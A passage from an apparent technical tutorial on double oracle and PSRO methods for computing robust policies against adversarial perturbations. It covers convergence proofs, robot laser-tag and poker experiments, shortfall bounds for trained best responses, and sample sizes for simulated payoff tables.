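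McAleer and colleagues change the restricted game instead. In their anytime double oracle algorithm, the defender still chooses from R, but the attacker may use the whole threat set. In a second game, the attacker is restricted and the defender is not. In round 2 of the example, the defender would choose between D2 and D3 against all four attacks. It would play D2 with probability 1/9 and D3 with probability 8/9, for a floor of 53.3 instead of 40. The attacker's best choice would still be A2, so the gap would be 26.7.

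With this method the gap never rises. Every mixture of the old policies is still available after a new policy joins the list, so the best achievable floor can't fall. By the same reasoning, the ceiling can't rise. The loop still ends at an equilibrium, after no more rounds than the game has pure strategies. But solving a game in which one side has all its options takes most of the computation that double oracle was meant to avoid. McAleer and colleagues describe it as infeasible in large games and use an approximation there.

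### From Benders' decomposition to two oracles

McMahan, Gordon and Blum developed the algorithm by extending Jacques Benders's 1962 method for splitting certain large linear programs into smaller ones. Their first version has an oracle for only one player.

Let h(y) be the highest score that any policy can achieve against the attacker mixture y. The attacker wants the y that minimises h(y), and the minimum is V. The score of a single policy is a linear function of y, so h is the maximum of a huge number of linear functions, one per policy. Benders' method approximates h by the maximum over the policies found so far. A linear program, which Benders called the master program, finds the y that minimises this approximation. The oracle then finds the policy that scores highest against that y. Adding this policy's linear function to the maximum makes the approximation exact at that y.

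The approximation leaves out some policies, so it never exceeds h, and its minimum is a lower bound on V. Adding a policy can raise this bound but never lower it. On the 4 by 4 game, the single-oracle version starts from D3 with all four attacks available and needs three rounds. Its lower bounds are 50, 53.3 and 60, and its upper bounds are 80, 70 and 60.

It achieves this by keeping every attack in the linear program, which is practical with only four attacks. In the problem McMahan, Gordon and Blum wanted to solve, an opponent might place two sensors in any of 100 positions, which gives 4,950 possible attacks. Each attack has its own list of costs for every location and movement, and storing them all would take too much memory. They therefore gave the attacker an oracle as well. The double oracle version stores only the attacks that have been best responses, but it loses the steadily rising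 floor.

### Planning a path past hidden sensors

In the 2003 paper's experiments, a robot plays laser tag among overturned tables and boxes in a hall at Carnegie Mellon University. The robot has to reach one of three goals while its opponent watches from hidden sensors. In one version the opponent has a single sensor, which can stand in any of four places and face in any of eight directions, giving 32 possible placements. The robot's pure strategies are paths, and the opponent's are sensor placements.

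McMahan, Gordon and Blum divided the hall into a grid and let the robot move in 16 directions. Moving to the next cell carried a penalty of 1, and longer moves carried proportionally larger penalties. Being seen added 10 to 20, depending on how close the sensor was. The payoffs are penalties, so lower values are better for the robot.

The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. Against a fixed mixture of placements, each cell has a known average cost of being seen, so the best response is the path through the grid with the lowest total cost. The algorithm finds this path exactly without listing the others. The opponent's oracle computed the expected cost of the robot's mixture under each placement and chose the placement with the highest.

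The baseline was CPLEX, a commercial solver, which worked on the whole problem as one linear program. All runs used a 1 GHz Pentium III computer.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Rounds | Double oracle | Direct linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 15 | 1.9 s | 56.8 s |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 47 | 8.4 s | 104.2 s |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 30 | 10.5 s | 2,835.4 s |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 14 | 10.2 s | 1,266.0 s |
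| 135 × 113 | 92 | 30 | 18.3 s | 8,713.0 s |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | 17 | 39.8 s | not run |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | 15 | 41.1 s | not run |

The largest speedup was a factor of 476, from 8,713 seconds to 18.3. This probably overstates the advantage, because CPLEX was running low on memory in the three problems where it took longest, and the double oracle times exclude the overhead of calling the solver. On the two smallest grids, where memory was not an issue, the factors were 30 and 12. The double oracle version was also faster than the single-oracle version on all seven problems, most clearly on those with many placements.

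The number of rounds hardly depended on the size of the map. With 32 placements, the loop took 15, 14 and 15 rounds, although the largest grid has 25 times as many cells as the smallest. With 328 placements on the smallest grid, it took 47. The robot had an enormous number of possible paths, but its list never held more than about 50. McMahan's thesis gives the tolerance as 0.005, which is negligible next to the cost of 1 for a single step, so the solutions are practically exact.

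Over 90% of the running time went into the shortest-path searches, and almost none into the linear programs for the restricted games. A slower oracle would therefore slow the whole algorithm nearly in proportion. The oracle was fast here only because the robot can't detect the sensors. If it could, it would learn during the run which placement it was facing, and the best response might be to check whether a corridor is watched before entering it. McMahan, Gordon and Blum note that this turns the problem into a partially observed Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve. A policy under attack often faces this harder problem, because it can learn about the attacker from what it observes during a run.

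### Best responses that tie

Even an exact oracle can return an unhelpful policy. Suppose the current attacker mixture only pushes a walking robot to the left. Any policy that handles those pushes perfectly is a best response, including one that falls over at the first push to the right. The proofs above hold whichever of the tied policies the oracle returns, but a policy that fails in every other situation adds little to the list, so the loop may need many more rounds.

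McMahan had this problem with poker, where an exact best response is also quick to compute. If one player's mixture never makes a certain bet, the other player's best response can do anything after that bet. To fix this, he required every mixture to give a probability of at least 0.0001 to the same player's best mixture so far. That mixture usually makes every kind of bet occasionally, so the other player's best response has to be sensible after any bet.

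Each strategy took up about 7 megabytes, so the poker program saved memory by merging low-probability strategies into one. This breaks the proof of termination, but McMahan described a way to restore convergence by gradually shifting to fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. On a compressed version of Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified form of poker in which the pot can reach $310, the program came within $0.20 of equilibrium in 130 minutes. CPLEX took 110 hours to do as well. In early tests on that game, a good implementation of fictitious play was about as fast as the new program, but on a compressed version of Texas hold'em, the program found tighter bounds in 6 minutes than fictitious play did in 2 hours.

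### Infinitely many policies and attacks

The proof of termination works by counting strategies, so it fails if there are infinitely many. Control problems usually have infinitely many, because a sensor offset can be any number between −ε and +ε and a network weight can be any real number.

Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, proved that the loop still works if both strategy sets are compact, the payoff is continuous and both oracles are exact. A set of vectors is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The allowed sensor offsets are an example, and so are the weights of a neural network if the designer caps their size. The payoff is continuous if a small enough change in either player's strategy changes the score as little as one likes. Under these conditions:

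- With a tolerance τ above zero, the loop stops after finitely many rounds. It returns a τ-equilibrium in which each player mixes finitely many strategies.
- With τ = 0, the loop may run for ever. If it does, some subsequence of its mixtures converges, and the limit of every convergent subsequence is an equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that a compact set cannot contain infinitely many strategies that are all far apart. If the loop keeps adding attacks, some new ones must eventually lie very close to old ones. The defender's mixture already accounts for the old attacks, so by continuity a nearly identical attack can't do much more damage.

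In more detail, suppose the loop never stops. Let x_k and y_k be the mixtures in round k and a_k the attack that the oracle finds in that round. Compactness makes it possible to pick out a sequence of rounds along which x_k, y_k and a_k approach limits x\*, y\* and â. An attack that has joined the list stays there, and in every later round x_k scores at least u(x_k, y_k) against it, because x_k is optimal in the restricted game. Passing to the limit gives

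u(x\*, â) ≥ u(x\*, y\*).

The attack a_k was also a best response to x_k, so no attack a in the threat set does more damage: u(x_k, a_k) ≤ u(x_k, a). In the limit this becomes

u(x\*, â) ≤ u(x\*, a) for every attack a.

Together the two lines imply that no attack can push the score of x\* below u(x\*, y\*). By the same argument with the roles exchanged, no policy can score more than u(x\*, y\*) against y\*, so the limits form an equilibrium. The floor and the ceiling both approach u(x\*, y\*) along these rounds, so the gap between them eventually falls below any positive tolerance.

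One of the paper's test games has infinitely many strategies but an equilibrium that uses only three. Each player picks a number between −1 and 1, and the first player receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. At equilibrium, the first player always picks 0.2, the second picks 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22, and the value of the game is −0.48. The double oracle loop reached this equilibrium much faster than fictitious play. Some continuous games have no exact equilibrium with finitely many strategies, but the theorem ensures that they always have an approximate one, and an operator could store only finitely many strategies anyway.

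The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Adam and colleagues left that question open. The mixtures may also never converge. For example, if two policies always score the same, the oracle may alternate between them forever. The guarantee still holds because the floor and the ceiling converge.

The continuity condition rules out games in which a small change in strategy can make the payoff jump. Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, mention the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. A single extra soldier can decide a battlefield, so the theorem doesn't apply. A pass-or-fail score in a simulator without random noise can jump in the same way, if a slightly stronger push is enough to make the robot fall.

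Kroupa and Votroubek extended the theorem to any number of players and to games that are not zero-sum, which would cover attackers whose aims are not simply the opposite of the defender's. But the restricted games become much harder to solve, and the resulting mixture no longer guarantees the defender a minimum payoff if the attacker departs from the equilibrium.

Both groups had trouble meeting the third condition, exact oracles, in their own experiments. For the games where each player chooses one number, Adam and colleagues took the best point on an evenly spaced grid. A grid with 100 points per dimension is easy to search for one number, but it would have 10²⁰ points for a network with ten weights. In several games, Kroupa and Votroubek used a local solver, which can stop at a strategy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

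## Replacing the exact best response with a deep RL agent

In the laser tag game, Dijkstra's algorithm could find the robot's best path because every cell of the grid had a known average cost. No comparable exact method exists for a neural policy that controls a walking robot, so PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, approximates each best response by training an agent with deep RL. The loop is almost the same, but its floor on the policy's performance is now only as reliable as the attack that training finds.

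### One round of PSRO

Lanctot and colleagues start each player's population with a single policy that acts at random. For a defender and an attacker, each round then has five steps:

1. Compute the mixtures x and y from the payoff table.
2. Create a new defender network and train it for many episodes. Before each episode, draw one attack from y and keep it until the episode ends.
3. Train a new attack network in the same way, against policies drawn from x.
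4. Freeze both networks and add them to the populations.
5. Simulate the new pairs of policies and attacks to fill in the missing cells of the payoff table.

Each learner trains against fixed opponents, so their policies don't change while it learns. In GRAD, Liang and colleagues' version of PSRO for defending against perturbations, the defender's network receives the altered readings. The attack network sees the true state, chooses the perturbation and receives the negative of the defender's reward.

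The 2024 survey by Bighashdel and colleagues lists three differences between PSRO and the original algorithm. PSRO trains its best responses instead of computing them exactly, it estimates payoffs by simulation, and it can train against mixtures other than the equilibrium of the restricted game. The mixture it trains against is called the meta-strategy. PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play if the meta-strategy weights all past opponents equally, and double oracle with learned responses if the meta-strategy is the equilibrium. The rest of this section uses the equilibrium, and the next section covers noise in the payoffs.

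### Why the learner needs a memory

The learner doesn't observe which opponent it is facing in an episode. Suppose the attacker mixture contains two attacks with equal probability. The first pushes the robot to the left with probability 0.9 at every step and to the right otherwise, and the second does the reverse. The first push is equally likely to go either way. After one push to the left, the learner is facing the first attack with probability 0.9, so the next push goes left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two pushes to the left, the probability that the next push goes left is 0.89.

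The best action therefore depends on what happened earlier in the episode, even if the robot is in the same position. This makes the learner's task a partially observed Markov decision process, with the opponent's identity as the hidden part of the state. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) describes two ways to turn the task back into an ordinary Markov decision process. One is to treat the whole history of the episode as the state. The other uses a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. If a player remembers everything it has seen and done, drawing a complete policy at the start is equivalent to drawing each action separately, with probabilities that depend on the history. In the example, these probabilities are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89.

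A network whose only input is the current state can't use this information and can at best learn a compromise between the two attacks. Lanctot et al. and Liang et al. both use recurrent networks, which carry a summary of earlier observations from step to step, though training isn't guaranteed to produce a good summary.

The attacker needs a memory too, because it may be able to tell from the robot's first movements which policy the operator drew. McMahan, Wu and colleagues show that the best attack is easy to compute in a finite problem, but their result covers one fixed policy and doesn't carry over to a mixture. If the attack network has no memory, the measured floor may be too high for an attacker who watches before acting.

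### Overfitting to a training partner

Training against a mixture requires a population of opponents. A simpler method is to train one defender and one attacker against each other. Lanctot and colleagues measured a weakness of this method using their own version of laser tag, in which two players move around a small map and score a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. They trained pairs of players in several runs that differed only in the random seed. They then matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another and recorded the two players' total reward.

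| Game and training method | Partners from the same run | Partners from different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest map, side by side | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Smallest map, against mixtures | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Largest map, side by side | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Largest map, against mixtures | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Collecting apples, side by side | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |

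The rows marked "against mixtures" come from a parallel version of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies at once, each against a mixture of lower levels. Side-by-side training did no harm in the apple game, where the players hardly need to respond to each other, but in laser tag the players had adapted to the habits of one partner.

These losses don't measure robustness to attack, because the game isn't zero-sum (a tag earns a point without costing the other player one) and the partners from other runs weren't trying to exploit anything. But a defender trained against a single attacker could adapt to that attacker's habits in the same way. Most of the benefit seems to come from training against a mixture rather than from playing one. When Lanctot and colleagues used only the policy from the highest level, the loss was 14.7% on the smallest map. On the largest map, it was 11.8%, compared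 with 15.0% for the full mixture.

Their other test used Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck that is small enough for a computer to find exact best responses and so calculate the true exploitability. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), an older method that uses neural networks in fictitious play. It then levelled off, and NFSP ended closer to equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that NFSP learned a more accurate mixture for situations deep in the game, whereas PSRO only mixes complete policies. PSRO scored higher against weak fixed opponents, but a defender who wants a guarantee needs low exploitability.

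### How much the measured figure can hide

Let F and C be the true floor and ceiling for the current mixtures. Suppose the trained attack allows the defender d₂ more than the best attack would, so the measured floor is F′ = F + d₂. Suppose the trained policy scores d₁ less than the best policy would, so the measured ceiling is C′ = C − d₁. Neither shortfall can be negative, because no response beats the best one. The true exploitability is then

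C − F = (C′ + d₁) − (F′ − d₂) = (C′ − F′) + d₁ + d₂.

If the shortfalls are at most d₁ and d₂, the true exploitability is at most the measured exploitability plus d₁ + d₂. Both shortfalls make the mixtures look better than they are. For example, suppose the measured floor is 58, the measured ceiling is 63, and the shortfalls are at most 3 for the policy and 5 for the attack. The true exploitability could then be as high as 13 instead of 5, and the true floor could be as low as 53.

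For the defender, a large shortfall d₁ means that the loop has missed a better policy, whereas a large d₂ means that the claimed guarantee is false. An operator with a limited budget should therefore cut back on training policies before cutting back on training attacks.

Measured exploitability can be negative. Suppose the defender's mixture scores 60 against the attacker's mixture, but the new policy scores only 57 against the attacker's mixture, and the defender's mixture scores 64 against the new attack. Measured exploitability is then 57 − 64 = −7. Liang and colleagues describe PSRO as stopping when this figure is zero or less, so two failed training runs would end the loop. An operator can avoid negative figures by comparing each new response with those already in the population and using the better one. Here the old responses achieve 60 on both sides, so the figure becomes zero, but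 the loop would still stop unless the operator trained again.

Liang and colleagues use the bound to prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium. They assume that every trained response is within ε/4 of the best one, and they stop the loop when the measured exploitability is below ε/2. The true exploitability is then below

ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε,

so neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

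Liang and colleagues also have to show that the loop stops. As with exact responses, every round that doesn't end the loop must add at least one new policy. They argue that with a fixed number of discrete actions and a limited number of steps, only finitely many deterministic policies exist, so the loop can't continue forever.

### A missed attack in the 4 by 4 game

In round 2 of the 4 by 4 game, the defender always plays D2 and the attacker always plays A2. D2 scores 80 against A2. The exact search finds A1, which reduces D2's score to 40. Suppose a training run replaces that search, misses A1 and returns A2 again.

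The measured floor is now 80. The best policy against A2 is D2, which scores 80, so the measured ceiling is also 80. The measured exploitability is zero, and the loop stops because neither player has anything new to add. By these measurements, D2 guarantees a success rate of 80%, but its true floor is 40 and no mixture can guarantee more than 60. Since d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 40, the true exploitability is 40, and the bound accounts for the whole error.

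A miss does less harm if the trainer returns an attack that isn't on the list yet. Suppose it had found A4, which holds D2 to 60. The measured exploitability would be 20, so A4 would join the list and the loop would continue. In the next restricted game, the defender would play D2 with probability 5/9 and D3 with probability 4/9, for a value of 66.7. The trainer would then get another chance to find A1, which would hold this mixture to 46.7.

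According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with the equilibrium as its meta-strategy eventually converges in a finite game if every search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. For this to work, the loop has to keep searching after a failure. If the attack trainer finds A1 in 30% of its runs, a single run misses it 70% of the time, five independent runs all miss it 17% of the time, and ten all miss it 3% of the time. The survey also mentions the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for the result when the search finds nothing better, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

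### The assumptions behind GRAD's proof

GRAD's proof assumes that there are finitely many deterministic policies, that there is a known bound on how far each approximate best response falls short of the exact one, and that every round before the algorithm terminates adds a new policy. All three assumptions are hard to satisfy with neural policies.

The set of policies can be infinite even when actions are discrete and the number of steps is limited. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies that react only to the current observation. But if an observation is a real number, such as a joint angle, there are infinitely many ways to divide its range between the two actions. Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated robots whose observations and actions are both continuous, so their proposition doesn't cover these experiments.

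Computers store each weight with limited precision, so the number of possible networks is finite. But the recurrent layer in GRAD, with 64 inputs and 64 hidden units, has about 33,000 weights, which at 32 bits each allow more than 10^300,000 combinations. A proof that the loop stops before it has used them all therefore has no practical value.

The limit on the shortfalls is a bigger problem, because for a large network nobody can check that every response is within ε/4 of the best. To calculate d₂, the operator would need the true best attack, which would make the trained one unnecessary. Finding a stronger attack outside the loop can show that d₂ was large, but failing to find one doesn't show that d₂ is small.

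Two training runs almost never end with identical weights, so nearly every round technically meets the requirement of a new policy. But the new network may behave just like an old one, or do worse against the meta-strategy than the policies already in the population. Adding such a network does no harm to the restricted game, since the solver can give it probability zero, but the round makes no progress.

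### Networks as strategies in a continuous game

Adam and colleagues' theorem for continuous games doesn't require a finite number of policies, so it may suit neural networks better. Each player's strategy would be the weights of its network. The theorem does require compact strategy sets, continuous payoffs and exact best responses.

Capping the size of every weight is an easy way to ensure compactness. Without a cap, a best response may not exist. Suppose a policy chooses the correct one of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is a weight. Increasing w always raises this probability, so no value of w is best. With a cap of 10, the probability reaches 0.99995, which is close enough to 1 for most purposes. In *Double Oracle Algorithm for Games with Non-compact Strategy Sets*, Štraitová (2026) studies the theory without such caps and names the possible lack of an equilibrium and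 of best responses among the main obstacles.

Whether the payoff is continuous in the policy's weights depends on how the policy chooses its actions. If it samples from a finite set of actions, a small change in the weights only slightly changes the action probabilities, and so the expected score over a limited number of steps, even if the environment is discontinuous. But if the policy always takes the most probable action, a tiny change in the weights can switch its choice between two nearly tied actions and alter the rest of the episode.

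Robots usually have continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. Suppose a robot scores 100 if its torque is at least 1, which keeps it upright, and 0 otherwise, because it falls. If a policy always outputs the same torque, its score jumps from 0 to 100 when that torque reaches 1. Contact between the feet and the ground creates similar jumps, as does ending an episode when the robot falls. The theorem doesn't apply when the score has such jumps. If the policy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the torque, the expected score rises smoothly, from 16 at an average torque of 0.9 to 84 at 1.1. PPO policies for continuous control normally include such noise during training. The noise restores continuity if the operator also keeps it in deployment and the attacker can't see the noisy action before altering it. An attacker who sees the action could cancel the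 noise and bring the jumps back.

With capped weights and suitable randomness, exact best responses are the only missing condition. Finding one is a global optimisation problem, because it requires the best of all possible weight settings. *Algorithms and Iterative methods for infinite games*, a thesis on double oracle for more than two players, also assumes exact best responses in its convergence proof and relies on global optimisation to find them. Global optimisation can work when a strategy consists of a few numbers, but no known method can find the best setting for a network with 33,000 weights in a robot simulator. Ordinary training searches only locally, so it can miss the best setting.

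Part of the theorem still holds without exact responses. In the proof by Adam and colleagues, the step that led to u(x\*, â) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) relied only on old attacks staying on the list, not on their being best responses. So if the loop ran forever, then along some subsequence of rounds the measured floor would approach a number no lower than u(x\*, y\*), and the measured ceiling a number no higher. The measured exploitability must therefore fall below any tolerance τ > 0 at some point. By the shortfall bound, the true exploitability is then at most τ + d₁ + d₂.

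This argument replaces the count of deterministic policies in GRAD's proof, so it also covers continuous control under the conditions above. It implies that the loop eventually stops however bad the training is, so we can't judge the quality of the mixture from the loop having stopped.

### Small errors at every step

Shortfalls can be large even if a trained network is nearly right in every situation. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, include a standard lemma that shows how the errors add up. (Michael Lanier is not the Lanier who developed FARR.) Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. Suppose the policy's action is never worse than the best action by more than ε_Q on this scale. Then from any starting state, the policy's total expected reward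 is within

ε_Q / (1 − γ)

of the best possible, where γ is the discount factor.

To see why, let D be the policy's largest total loss from any state. The loss from a state is the error made there, which is at most ε_Q, plus the discounted loss from the next state onwards, which is at most γD. So D ≤ ε_Q + γD, which gives D ≤ ε_Q/(1 − γ). Lanier and Vorobeychik use γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 per step can become a total loss of 1.0. With γ = 0.999, it could become 10.

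How serious this is depends on the reward. A robot that can receive up to 1 at every step can reach a discounted total of 100, and a loss of 1.0 is only 1% of that. But if the only reward is a single 1 for completing the task, a loss of 1.0 is the whole reward, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

Lanier and Vorobeychik apply the lemma to MetaDOAR, a method for training attackers and defenders on large computer networks. To save time, a small selector network picks the most promising devices at each step (3 out of 1,000 in their standard setting), and the main policy can act only on those. If no action the selector discards is more than ε_Q better than the best one it keeps, and the policy chooses perfectly among the remaining actions, then the lemma limits the total shortfall. For an attacker, this would be a limit on d₂.

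The lemma's conditions are hard to meet in practice. The proof assumes a fixed opponent and observations that reveal the full state, and it requires the exact Q\*, which nobody has for a large simulator. A single state in which the selector drops the one good action can determine ε_Q, even if the policy rarely reaches it. MetaDOAR also reuses stored estimates of action values when the situation looks similar, and Lanier and Vorobeychik give no error bound for this. The lemma is still a useful warning that a long episode can turn an error too small to notice into a large shortfall.

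### Training budget, warm starts and seeds

Published training budgets vary widely. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues ran at most 20 rounds and raised the number of training episodes per round from 25,000 to 250,000. Of the settings they tuned, the learning rate mattered most. Liang and colleagues trained GRAD for 10 million steps on the three easier robots (about 20 hours on a single GPU) and 20 million on the two harder ones (about 40 hours). The older methods that alternate between training one agent and one attacker used 2 million or 10 million steps, so some of GRAD's advantage over them may come from longer training.

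An operator can also make the search for attacks easier. In the attack that Liang and colleagues use on observations, a trained network chooses only the direction in which the victim's behaviour should change, and a separate calculation finds the change in the readings that pushes it that way. The network therefore has less to learn than if it chose every altered reading itself. Liang and colleagues also raise the limits on the perturbation gradually from zero over the first half of training, so that the defender doesn't face the full attack before it has learned to walk.

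A network that starts from random weights in each round has to relearn basic skills such as walking. A warm start avoids this by copying the weights of an earlier policy. The parallel version of PSRO by Lanctot and colleagues saves time by letting policies at higher levels start learning before those below them have finished. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues describes NeuPL, which stores the whole population of policies in one network so that they can share skills.

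Related policies may fail on the same inputs, in which case mixing them gains little. A warm start can also cause the failure in the 4 by 4 game. An attack trainer that starts from A2 in round 2 already has an attack that works fairly well, and small steps may never lead it to A1. It is safer to start some runs from old weights and others from scratch.

Liang and colleagues trained each method ten times with different seeds and reported the agent with the median robustness, which fairly shows what the method usually produces. When searching for the best attack, however, the operator should keep the most damaging result, since a real attacker needs only one that works. More seeds can't help if the training method can't find a certain kind of attack at all, so it is also worth varying the method.

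### Sharing data between the players

Standard PSRO collects separate training data for each player. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek tried to avoid this with a method called Joint Experience Best Response. In each round, all players follow their current mixtures for a set number of episodes, and the method trains every player's new response on those same episodes. This halves the number of training episodes with two players, and the reduction is larger with more players.

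The recordings mostly show what the current mixtures do. A best response may depend on actions that neither player has tried, and the learner can't estimate their value from the recordings. In Kuhn poker, which has only a few situations, the shared data covered everything and the method stayed close to standard PSRO. In Leduc poker it got stuck at a much higher exploitability. This is a serious weakness for a defender, who may have no data on an attack like A1 because no earlier attack resembles it.

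Bighashdel and colleagues tested several remedies in Leduc poker, with 100 rounds and 10,000 episodes per training budget:

| Method | Training episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PSRO | 2 million | Lowest exploitability |
| Shared data only | 1 million | Stuck far from equilibrium |
| Old behaviour wherever data is scarce | 1 million | Better, but too cautious |
| Random actions 10% of the time | 1 million | Moderate improvement |
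| Actions of the response in training 50% of the time | 1 million | Close to standard PSRO |
| The same, with separate training every tenth round | 1.1 million | About equal to standard PSRO |

The best remedies let each player partly act out the response it is still learning. This adds data where the new response needs it and shows each player how its opponent is about to change. The results are averages over three seeds, and the poker responses were calculated from an estimated model of the game instead of coming from a deep network. In three simulations with moving agents, where the responses were deep networks, the version with 50% exploration again did about as well as standard PSRO.

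Bighashdel and colleagues also proved a bound for the versions with exploration. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and δ the probability of exploring. If each response earns a payoff within ε of the best possible against the exploring opponents, the final mixtures form an equilibrium up to an error of ε + 2Rδ. At the best setting, δ = 0.5, the added term equals R, so the bound holds for any pair of mixtures and guarantees nothing. At δ = 0.1, the added term is a fifth of R.

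Even the smaller figure is doubtful for long episodes. The proof treats δ as the total change in the opponent's mixture, which would be right if the opponent decided once per episode whether to explore, but in the method it decides at every step. With δ = 0.1 and ten decisions, the opponent explores at least once in 65% of episodes, so the response may be trained against behaviour quite different from what the bound assumes.

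When the responses were deep networks, Bighashdel and colleagues measured exploitability by training three new responses for each player from different starting weights and keeping the best, rather than relying on the shared data. They trained each new response for 100,000 episodes, compared with 50,000 during the loop.

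## Estimating the payoff table by simulation

No formula gives the average score of one neural network against another, so PSRO estimates each entry in its payoff table by averaging scores over many simulated episodes. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) call a game built from such averages an empirical game.

With k policies and k attacks, the table has k² entries, and adding another policy and attack creates 2k + 1 more. The 20th pair adds 39 entries and the 100th adds 199. Training a pair takes about the same compute each round, so in a long run the simulations can take more compute than the training.

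### From errors in the table to errors in the mixture

Let τ be the largest error in any entry (in earlier sections it was the tolerance for stopping the loop). When the solver finds an equilibrium of the estimated table, the floor and the ceiling in that table both equal its value v. As noted earlier, errors of at most τ move each of them by at most τ, because every score is a weighted average of entries. Within the true restricted game, therefore,

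ceiling − floor ≤ (v + τ) − (v − τ) = 2τ.

Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved a version for games with any number of players, including games that aren't zero-sum. In their version, each player can gain at most 2τ by switching strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, both players' gains add up to at most 2τ.

The factor of two is necessary. Suppose there is one attack, against which D1's true score is 0.52 and D2's is 0.48. If each estimate is off by 0.02, both can appear to score 0.50. A solver that then picks D2 loses 0.04, which is twice the error.

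This bound applies only to the policies and attacks in the table. In round 2 of the 4 by 4 game, τ was zero, but the true floor was 40 points below the restricted value. Only the search for best responses can find a missing attack, no matter how many episodes are run per entry. If the search finds a response that is weaker than the best one, the difference is added to 2τ.

### How many episodes the table needs

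Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent episodes is off by τ or more:

probability of an error of at least τ ≤ 2e^(−2nτ²).

A 20 by 20 table has 400 entries, so the chance that at least one of them is off by this much is at most 400 times as large. For 95% confidence in all the entries at once, the operator needs

800e^(−2nτ²) ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(16,000) / (2τ²).

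With τ = 0.02, each entry needs about 12,100 episodes, and the full table needs about 4.8 million. The operator then knows that the mixtures are within 0.04 of equilibrium in the restricted game.

| Table | Largest error τ | Episodes per entry | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.05 | 1,936 | 0.77 million |
| 20 × 20 | 0.02 | 12,100 | 4.8 million |
| 20 × 20 | 0.01 | 48,400 | 19.4 million |
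| 100 × 100 | 0.02 | 16,100 | 161 million |

Halving the error requires four times as many episodes. A larger table hardly changes the number of episodes needed per entry, but it has many more entries. In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) give the same formula for scores with any range c, where the number of episodes is multiplied by c². They also point out that a zero-sum game needs estimates for only one player.

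Published tables often rest on far fewer episodes. Tuyls and colleagues analysed three versions of the Go program AlphaGo using records of 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairs. They concluded with 78% confidence that every win rate was within 0.15 of the truth. At that confidence, the apparent best version was guaranteed only to be within 0.30 of equilibrium. Estimating every win rate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence would have taken about 6,000 games per pair.

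Hoeffding's inequality covers the noisiest possible scores, where every episode scores either 0 or 1. If the noise is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 480 episodes per entry are enough for the 20 by 20 table. An operator can also reduce the noise by adjusting scores for chance events. In a simulated supply-chain contest that took seven hours of processor time per run, customer demand was the main source of noise. According to Wellman and colleagues, adjusting the scores for the demand in each run cut the number of simulations needed by up to half.

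In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to find an ε-equilibrium, as Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) note in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*. They show that in some games about 1/ε samples are enough to find two mixtures whose score against each other is close to the game's value, but this is a much weaker condition than equilibrium. For example, in the game solved by hand, D1 scores exactly the value, 60, against an attacker who plays A1 and A2 equally often, yet D1's floor is 30.

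### Entries that don't affect the equilibrium

*Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) proves that finding an exact equilibrium can require knowing every entry of the table. The proof uses a game whose equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability. If the equilibrium uses only a few strategies, many entries don't affect whether it is an equilibrium.

In the 4 by 4 game, the defender mixes D1 and D2 and the attacker mixes A1 and A2. To check whether the defender could do better by switching, we need the scores of all four policies against A1 and A2. To check the same for the attacker, we need the scores of D1 and D2 against all four attacks. Together, these checks use 12 of the 16 entries. The other four, for D3 and D4 against A3 and A4, could be any numbers, and the two mixtures would still form an equilibrium.

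Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, turned this observation into a sharper error bound and a sampling method. (This is Michael Lanier, who also developed MetaDOAR.) Let e_ij be the estimated entry minus the true one. Against the attacker mixture y, policy i has a true score equal to its estimated score minus the sum over j of y_j · e_ij. The defender's mixture x is optimal in the estimated table, so no policy has a higher estimated score than x does. It follows that the defender's true gain from switching is at most

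max over i of (−sum over j of y_j · e_ij) + sum over i and j of x_i · y_j · e_ij.

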